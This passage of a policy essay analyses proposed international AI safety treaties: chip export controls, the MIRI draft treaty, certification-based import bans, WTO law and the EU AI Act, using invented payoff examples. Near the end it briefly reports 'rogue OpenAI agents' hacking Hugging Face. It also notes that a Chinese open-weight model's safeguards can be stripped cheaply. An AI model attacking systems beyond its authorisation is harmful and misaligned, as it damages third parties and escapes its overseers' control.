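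By the end of November, the framework's prospects had worsened. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations were now arguing that the relevant part of MARPOL did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO then used the day reserved for the adoption vote to continue its regular meeting, which ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote.

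Instead, the countries agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the original framework's supporters, and the United States and Saudi Arabia as leaders of the group that blocked it. The outline replaces the two sets of emission targets with a single set that would later split in two. It also lets companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund.

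Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiations will resume in April 2027 on the new text rather than the framework. The rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to implement. A tipping treaty would have required the willing countries to go ahead without the rest and, with the United States among the opponents, to be ready for a costly response.

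## Agreements that deny AI chips to outsiders

The United States used its economic power to delay an agreement in the shipping talks. It would have the most to withhold under a treaty on AI chips, because an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the specialized chips that developers use to train advanced AI systems. Some researchers want the United States to use this position to bring other countries under common safety rules. The public good would be a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, and a country would contribute by limiting what its own developers do.

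### Two proposals

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would apply common safety standards to the most capable AI systems and share the benefits of AI with poorer members. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments, and could do so with export controls on chips and large amounts of cloud computing. The shared benefits might include cash or cheap access to AI models, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid developing countries.

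In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted all the articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

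The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that several models had passed by 2025, and restrict research into better training methods. Owners would have to keep a cluster in a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the draft as its example of such an agreement.

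| | Chips for Peace | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and democratic allies | The United States and China |
| Outsiders | Members can "exclude noncomplying states from access to the chips and data centers" | "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties" |
| Entry into force | No terms | No minimum number of parties in the closing articles |
| Leaving | Noncompliant states "would risk being expelled"; no terms for withdrawal | 12 months' notice, if events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" |

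Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders "a presumption of denial". Even members could buy chipmaking equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, because a country might otherwise join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

A country that withdrew would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This protects the remaining members, but it also makes joining riskier for a country that already has many chips, because it would lose the use of them if it later regretted joining and withdrew.

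Both proposals lack an entry-into-force threshold, and a threshold based only on the number of signatures wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years. A hundred other signatures would add little without those two countries, so the threshold would have to name particular countries or require a share of the world's chip supply. The ozone treaty's threshold also took size into account.

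Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would be unlikely to accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing. It already does this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The gain from staying out, and the penalty

Most countries would gain little by staying out. They have no company training models anywhere near the limit, and under either proposal they could keep using AI that meets the rules. Only the few countries that hope to lead in AI would gain much by staying out, and a treaty needs them.

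Under the MIRI draft, outsiders couldn't buy chips, but they could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centers unless the members chose to ban that too. Members could also take "Protective Actions" against any country that tried to build superintelligence. These would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centers.

Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions. But the promise would bind only members, so it has the same weakness as Nordhaus's ban on retaliation against his climate club. The threat of force might discourage countries from staying out more than any trade restriction could, but a nuclear-armed outsider could threaten force in return. No experiment on tipping treaties has tested anything like this.

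### An invented example with one main supplier

Suppose that one of five countries makes nearly all the advanced chips, and that staying out of the treaty is worth 3 to each of the other four (all numbers here are invented). An outsider loses 4 if the supplier is a member and stops selling to it, plus 0.5 for each other member. It gains by joining if it would otherwise lose more than 3.

The table shows how much an outsider loses, depending on how many of the three remaining countries have joined.

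| Other members besides the supplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier is a member | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Supplier is a member, but the outsider has some chips of its own | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Supplier is not a member | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Once the supplier has joined, each other country gains by joining even if it expects no others to. The countries therefore don't have to trust one another, and the agreement can't get stuck with too few members. If the supplier stays out, the other countries can't impose a large enough penalty, however many of them join.

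Now suppose that the four customers start making their own chips, so that each loses 2 instead of 4 when it is cut off from the supplier. A customer then gains by joining only if the other three join too. If only two others join, it loses 3 whether it joins or stays out, so it is indifferent. The four customers are now in a tipping game. A customer that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not expects to lose 2.75 by staying out, which is less than the 3 it loses by joining, so staying out is risk-dominant.

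Retaliation can have the same effect as homemade chips. Suppose a sixth country refines a mineral that everyone needs, stays out of the treaty and stops selling to members, so each member loses 2. A country that joins then avoids a loss of 4 but loses 2 from the mineral cutoff. Again, it gains only if the three others have joined.

The supplier has to weigh its own lost sales. Suppose it gets the same payoffs from the public good as any country in the five-country example at the start, but loses 1 for each country it stops supplying. With no treaty, it gets 5. If everyone joins, it gets 10 and loses no sales. With one holdout it gets 7, and with two it gets 4, which is less than with no treaty. If it is the only member, it gets −2.

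So when the customers have no chips of their own, the supplier can safely join first, because they will follow. When they have some, the supplier gains only if at least three of them join, and it would want them to commit beforehand, as players did under the Multilateral rule in the 2022 experiment.

A holdout might also wait for the supplier to give in, since the supplier would gain 1 by selling to it again. Whether the supplier held firm would depend on how dangerous it thought the holdout would be with more chips.

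### Chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States already requires a license to export advanced chips to companies based in China. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, it extended these controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US Commerce Department called the change a "logical extension" of the existing requirement, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

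AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies that run data centers in those countries are exempt. Overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or may lose future access to American chips.

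The Netherlands and Japan, both US allies, introduced their own licensing rules for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. The Dutch rules are especially important because ASML, which is based in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors and military equipment. In November 2025, during a trade truce, China suspended the ban for a year.

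The new American rule put that suspension at risk. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, China instead extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports of such goods to American military users stayed in force.

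In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, every outsider retaliates at once. China did so in 2024, but in 2026 it had not retaliated by the end of November, perhaps because it was still negotiating with the United States. The extension was also for two months instead of a year, so China could soon bring its mineral ban back. A ban aimed only at the United States would hurt the chip supplier but not other members, so it might do more to deter the supplier from starting a treaty than to deter others from joining.

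### Why these controls are not a tipping treaty

China can't end the American controls by adopting AI safety rules. In the example's terms, it loses 4 whether or not it limits its developers, so the loss gives it no reason to limit them. The controls may still serve their stated purpose of keeping sensitive technology from a rival.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) explains that the November rule applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company can't become exempt by training its models more carefully. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, even a country that refused to sign could escape the trade ban by keeping to the limits.

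Malaysia or Thailand might get better terms by stopping the flow of chips to China. The penalty would then depend on a government's behavior, but not on whether it had adopted any safety rules.

The November rule also formally rescinded an earlier American system that looked a little more like a club. Under that system, the Biden administration had sorted every country into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Countries outside that set had a reason to bargain for better terms, but the Trump administration announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

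To turn its controls into a tipping treaty, the United States would have to promise chips to any country that accepted the rules, including China, and China would have to believe the promise. Recent US policy gives China little reason to believe it. In less than two years, the US government dropped one set of restrictions, approved some chip sales to China and then tightened its controls again just before a summit. A treaty could make the promise more reliable, but a government that wants to keep its rival behind might be unwilling to make such a promise.

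No AI accord from late 2026 fills this gap. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but it sets no common risk limits or deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Without a shared limit, signatories have no clear way to identify free riders and therefore no basis for penalizing them.

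Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is closer to what the MIRI draft would need, because it involves the two countries that matter most. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology. So the two governments are discussing AI safety and chip access at the same time without making one depend on the other.

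### Why chips might be easier than carbon

A climate club threatens outsiders' trade in general, so its members need a large share of the world economy. Hagen and Schneider put that share at well above half when outsiders retaliate. A chip treaty needs only the countries that control the supply. O'Keefe writes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that probably only two or three factories can make most of these chips, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory they need.

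These suppliers are in several countries, and any of their governments could break the agreement. In an ordinary cartel, a single defector can sell customers everything the other members withhold. But an outsider that wants to make advanced chips needs products from nearly all of these suppliers. If the Netherlands sold it lithography machines, the outsider would still need memory, chip designs and years of experience in running a factory. One defector would therefore do less harm at first, though its machines could eventually help the outsider replace the other suppliers.

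Withholding chips also limits the harm an outsider can do. A tariff leaves a polluter's power stations running, but a country without enough chips can't train the largest models. Members therefore have a reason to withhold chips even when it costs them sales, which makes the threat more believable. Ports had a similar reason to turn away tankers without separate ballast tanks. Withholding chips also makes staying out less attractive, because a country gains little from the freedom to train large models without them.

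MIRI's governance team goes further and argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could succeed without every country joining. But the treaty would then restrain outsiders rather than tip them into joining, and its members would have to keep enforcing the penalties for as long as the danger lasted.

### Substitutes

The most serious threat to such a treaty is chips that outsiders make themselves. These would replace the Nvidia chips that members withhold, so countries would lose less by staying out. Substitutes for CFCs, by contrast, made it easier for countries to join the ozone treaty.

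China is developing its own AI chips. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes Huawei as the national champion trying to catch up with Nvidia in advanced AI chips. O'Keefe accepted in 2024 that if China succeeded in building an independent chip industry, his agreement "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Export controls probably speed this up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy foreign chips.

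By mid-November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government had approved sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Threatening to cut off direct sales would therefore have little effect on China now, and a treaty would have to offer to restore them instead. In the example, regaining something worth 4 is as good a reason to join as avoiding a loss of 4. But the offer becomes less valuable as China builds more chip factories, so the United States may have more to bargain with now than it will in a few years.

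Better training methods also reduce the value of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in four years a developer would need only about 12 chips to do what takes 1,000 today. This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. But outsiders could continue the research, and ideas are much harder to stop at a border than hardware.

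Existing stocks would also delay the penalty. AI chips typically stay in use for a few years, so a country that bought many before the treaty began could put off deciding whether to join. A tariff, by contrast, starts costing an outsider money immediately.

### Smuggling and rented computing

Smuggling weakens the penalty in the same way as domestic chip production. If smugglers could supply half of the chips an outsider used to buy, the outsider's loss in the example would fall from 4 to about 2, and the supplier's membership would no longer be enough to make the outsider join. Customs officers failed to stop the illegal trade in CFCs, and chips are worth far more for their size.

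Developers need thousands of chips to build a leading model, and they usually put them in a few large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, but that a cluster of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find. Smuggling may therefore be less of a problem than it was for CFCs as long as dangerous models need large data centers, but it may become a bigger one if training methods keep improving and developers need fewer chips.

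Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, so many had no need to smuggle them. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies while the Biden-era rule went unenforced.

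The November rule closes only part of this gap. EconoTimes reports that the threshold for certain data center access is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of computing power. By the conversion in the MIRI draft, that is about 760 H100 chips, or 47 times the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. A customer using that much computing power could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft's ban begins, in about two weeks, and could match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about two months.

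The two thresholds differ because the American rule is meant to keep China from using large amounts of American technology, while the MIRI draft is meant to stop everyone from training more capable models. A treaty with the draft's aims would need much more intrusive monitoring than today's controls do, and it would have to cover American data centers too.

Members have more control over outsiders who rent chips than over those who buy them. A data center can cut off a customer in minutes, but a government can't easily recover chips that a company has already exported. Inspectors can also check what a rented chip is doing, which is why the MIRI draft would let outsiders rent chips in monitored facilities. But allowing rentals gives members less leverage to make outsiders join, since a country that can rent most of the computing power it needs loses little by staying out.

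### Rivals who want to lead

A country may also care more about leading in AI than about trade. Suppose leadership raises the value of staying out from 3 to 8. In the example, an outsider loses at most 5.5, even when every other country has joined, so a country that values leadership this much stays out.

The United States, as the supplier, may also value its lead. Admitting China and selling it chips would then have a drawback that could outweigh the sales lost by keeping China out. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, no player earned anything by finishing ahead of the others, and everyone did better under full cooperation than with none. Two governments that each mainly want to stay ahead of the other can't both gain from cooperating, because one gains only what the other loses.

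Fear of a catastrophe could change this. A government that thinks an unrestricted race might kill its own population gains much less from staying out of a treaty, and may mainly want to know that its rival will stop too. Scher and colleagues write that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and their plan depends on that changing. If both governments became worried enough, they could probably start a treaty without threatening each other, and would need the chip penalty mostly to bring in other countries.

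## Agreements that restrict AI services from outsiders

A country that makes no AI chips cannot withhold them from others, but it can refuse to buy AI from countries with weak safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international agreement under which an International AI Organization, which does not exist yet, would certify countries that regulated AI to a common standard. Certified countries would then ban imports of AI, and of goods made with it, from all other countries.

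### Certifying countries

The organization would check whether a country had written the standard into its laws and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, so that foreign officials learned as little as possible about how the leading models work. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt.

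Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that countries require a license to train any model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. (The MIRI draft would ban training above that threshold.) Companies that train large models would also need a license, as would data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Aviation is one of their main precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight but leaves enforcement to governments. If a country's oversight falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from the United States, and China and the European Union have related policies. Even a careful airline can lose access to the largest markets if its government's regulator is weak.

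Under the import rule, members would allow the sale of an AI product only if its whole supply chain was in certified countries. Moving a model to a server in a certified country wouldn't make it acceptable if developers had trained it in an uncertified one.

Members could add a matching export rule and stop selling chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries. But Trager and colleagues expect that certification alone would probably not entitle a country to buy them. A rival could then adopt the rules and still get no chips, which is also a problem with today's American chip controls.

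Later versions of the proposal differ mainly in how firmly they commit members to these restrictions. In the original, requiring members to restrict trade is an option. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards for certification and says the export ban could be another. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes "basic" enforcement, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade, from "strong" enforcement, in which a country must write the restrictions into law before it can get a certificate. It adds that neither needs a treaty.

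Under the strong version, a country that kept buying from outsiders would lose its certificate. This addresses a weakness of the Bologna clubs, where many players contributed but left the punishing to others.

### Losing customers as a penalty

An import ban stops an outsider from selling to members, so the penalty depends on the members' share of its foreign market. Suppose staying out is worth 3 to a country, as in the five-country example, and the country also earns a profit by selling AI abroad. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of that profit it loses.

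| Profit from AI sales abroad | Members buy 25% | Members buy 50% | Members buy 75% | Members buy 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A country that earns 12 benefits from joining once members buy more than a quarter of its exports. A country that earns 4 benefits only if members buy more than three quarters, and a country that earns 2 never benefits.

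As in the laboratory game, each new member increases the penalty for those still outside. Every member added the same amount in the laboratory, but here a large market adds much more than a small one. The European Union could close off more of an outsider's market than dozens of small countries could.

Scher and colleagues would begin with chip export controls, which need only the few countries that control the supply. An import ban needs many buyers or a few very large ones, but any country can take part, including one with no AI industry.

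The import rule also puts more pressure on countries with large AI exports than on others. Most countries sell little or no AI abroad, so a ban on their AI services would cost them almost nothing. They would join mainly to keep access to members' chips and models, which the export rule would deny to outsiders.

Even under an import ban, an outsider with plenty of chips and a large home market could go on training dangerous models for its own customers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that any capacity sufficient to violate an AI agreement must be under a control regime, and an import ban alone doesn't meet this condition.

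Trager and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a key country's departure could set off a cascade. Suppose members buy 85% of the AI exports of the country that earns 4. That country would lose 3.4 by leaving, so it stays. If a member that buys 35% of its exports drops out, the exporting country would lose only 2 by leaving, and it leaves too. Its departure then reduces the penalty that the remaining members would face for leaving.

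The agreement would be hard to start for the same reason. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a few major players if necessary, but those players might control too little of the market to attract anyone else. The first members could instead sign a commitment that took effect only once members accounted for a fixed share of the world's AI imports. The ozone and tanker treaties had thresholds based on size, and the groups that committed in this way did best in the 2022 experiment.

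### A hosted chatbot

An import ban would be easiest to enforce against a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers. Member countries would usually know which company ran it, and they could order app stores to remove it, payment companies to refuse its charges and internet providers to block its address. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location, but a bank or hospital probably wouldn't risk breaking the law for a cheaper chatbot. The developer would probably lose most of its paying customers in member countries.

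A banned model is harder to find inside somebody else's service. A company in a certified country could sell a travel assistant under its own name and secretly send every question to a model abroad. Regulators couldn't reliably tell from the answers which model had produced them. They would have to demand records from the company and punish it for false ones, which is feasible for large companies but much less so for thousands of small ones.

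A restriction on a hosted model can reach further than intended. In June 2026, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. An import ban would depend on customers' location, which is easier to establish than their nationality.

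The episode also suggests that the export rule is weaker when outsiders can easily replace the AI that members withhold, because members then lose sales without giving outsiders much reason to join. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warns that unpredictable interruptions to American services could push customers toward cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good.

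### A product designed with AI

Suppose an engineer in an uncertified country uses a local AI system to design a pump, and a factory there makes it out of ordinary steel. A customs officer inspecting the pump could not tell which software the engineer used, or whether the engineer used AI at all. The ozone treaty's parties dropped their planned ban on electronics made with CFCs for much the same reason.

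Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody auditing, which the timber industry uses to trace wood from the forest to the shop. Each company keeps records, which auditors can check by comparing, for example, the amount of certified wood a sawmill buys with the amount it sells. But an AI system can produce any number of designs without using up a material that an auditor could count. A pump maker might also have dozens of suppliers whose engineers sometimes consult a chatbot.

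Members could more realistically regulate AI that is still in the product when it crosses the border, such as the driver-assistance software in a car. An inspector can test that software, and the manufacturer has to know where it came from to maintain it.

Another option is to restrict whole categories of goods from uncertified countries, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. Customs officers already record where goods come from, so this would be simple to enforce. It would also threaten a manufacturing country with far larger losses than a ban on its chatbots. But it would resemble Nordhaus's uniform tariff and could provoke the same retaliation. It would not cover goods, such as a pump, that a company in a certified country had designed with an uncertified model.

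### An open-weight model already on members' computers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run it (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Most Chinese AI labs release their models this way, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission.

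These models are now widely used. In the year to July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In six months of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 3 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures reported in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026).

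Chinese state media relayed these numbers, but they come from an American company. More importantly, downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download the same model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers.

Chinese open-weight models are also powerful enough to matter for safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as the American model Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

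If members banned such a model after their companies had downloaded it, customs officers could not keep it out. The committees found that a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. An inspector with access to the weights could compare them with those of published models, but if a developer had trained a new model on the old one's answers, the two might have no weights in common. Members would have to look for the model on their own companies' computers, and would mostly have to rely on what the companies told them.

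Most of the harm from a US ban on Chinese models would also fall on the United States rather than China. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, both told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The developers would therefore lose no revenue from these two companies under a ban, while DoorDash estimates that replacing one of the models it uses could take six months.

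This gives members a reason not to impose the ban, which makes the threat less believable. In the table's terms, the outsider earns no profit from these users, so the penalty is zero however many countries join.

The penalty could grow if Chinese developers start charging more of their users. The committees report that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Members could also ban future versions and the paid services that many developers of open-weight models run on their own servers. Chinese models processed 34 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in one week of August 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, while American models processed 9 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but this usage suggests that Chinese models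 have paying customers whom a ban could drive away.

The United States has so far considered narrower restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. A proposed defense bill would also cover models derived from listed Chinese ones. Neither bill had become law by mid-October 2026, and private companies could still use the models.

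Such rules are easier to enforce than a general ban because a government can require its suppliers to declare which models they use. But like the American chip controls, they would give China no reason to adopt safety rules.

### What trade law allows

An agreement that banned AI services from some countries but not others would be hard to reconcile with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's services agreement (GATS) generally requires members to treat similar services from all other members alike. Members have also promised to open particular service sectors to foreign companies. They made most of those promises in the 1990s, so lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot falls under an old category such as data processing. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

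Agreements that restrict AI services from outsiders rely on exceptions to trade rules. Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) allows measures necessary to protect life and health, among other aims, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think import and export controls based on an international standard would probably pass this test if they effectively reduced the risks.

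A dispute that Trager and colleagues cite suggests where such agreements might fail. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on foreign gambling websites. In 2005 the WTO's appeals judges accepted that such restrictions could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it applied them equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races. A country that banned foreign AI for safety reasons would likewise need to hold its own developers to the same standard.

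The other dispute involved an American ban on shrimp from countries without a certificate for protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the appeals judges objected to how the United States applied the ban, partly because it kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used turtle-safe nets. They accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States made its rules more flexible.

A developer with a safe model in an uncertified country could make the same complaint. Members could address it by approving individual companies, but that would give those companies' governments less reason to join the agreement.

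GATS also has a security exception, Article XIV bis, which lets a country take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues present this as broad permission, but it applies only in certain situations, such as supplying armed forces, handling nuclear materials, and war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over a similar exception for goods, a WTO panel decided that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. A general concern about another country's AI regulation might not qualify.

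### The EU AI Act as a condition of market access

The European Union's AI Act already makes access to a large market depend on following safety rules, but it applies them to companies and their products instead of certifying countries. European and foreign developers that sell AI in the EU must follow the same rules, and an American or Chinese company can comply even if its government has signed no agreement. The tanker standard was similar in that ports could admit any ship with the right tanks, whatever flag it flew.

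The Act is only partly in effect. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines for their developers |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| December 2026 | Additional bans, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for some systems already on sale before August |
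| December 2027 | Rules for AI in listed high-risk uses |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The marking rule could help regulators recognize AI-generated text and pictures, but it would not show them that AI was used to design the pump, because only the engineer's files would carry the mark.

In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission had requested the standards in 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models. An international organization would need comparable standards before it could certify anyone, and its members would have to agree on them without the EU's shared laws and institutions.

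The European Commission has begun enforcement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. The signatories warn that the strictest rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

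As with the EU's carbon border charge, the Act's penalty doesn't grow when another country adopts similar rules, unless that country also restricts access to its market, so the Act is not a tipping treaty. It also gives the American and Chinese governments little reason to regulate developers that sell only at home. But the EU could start without waiting for other countries, and it risks no coordination failure if none follow.

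The EU still wants a global agreement, which its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, she has warned that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. A developer that sells nothing in Europe could cause a similar incident there, and it would lose no European customers if the EU restricted its services.
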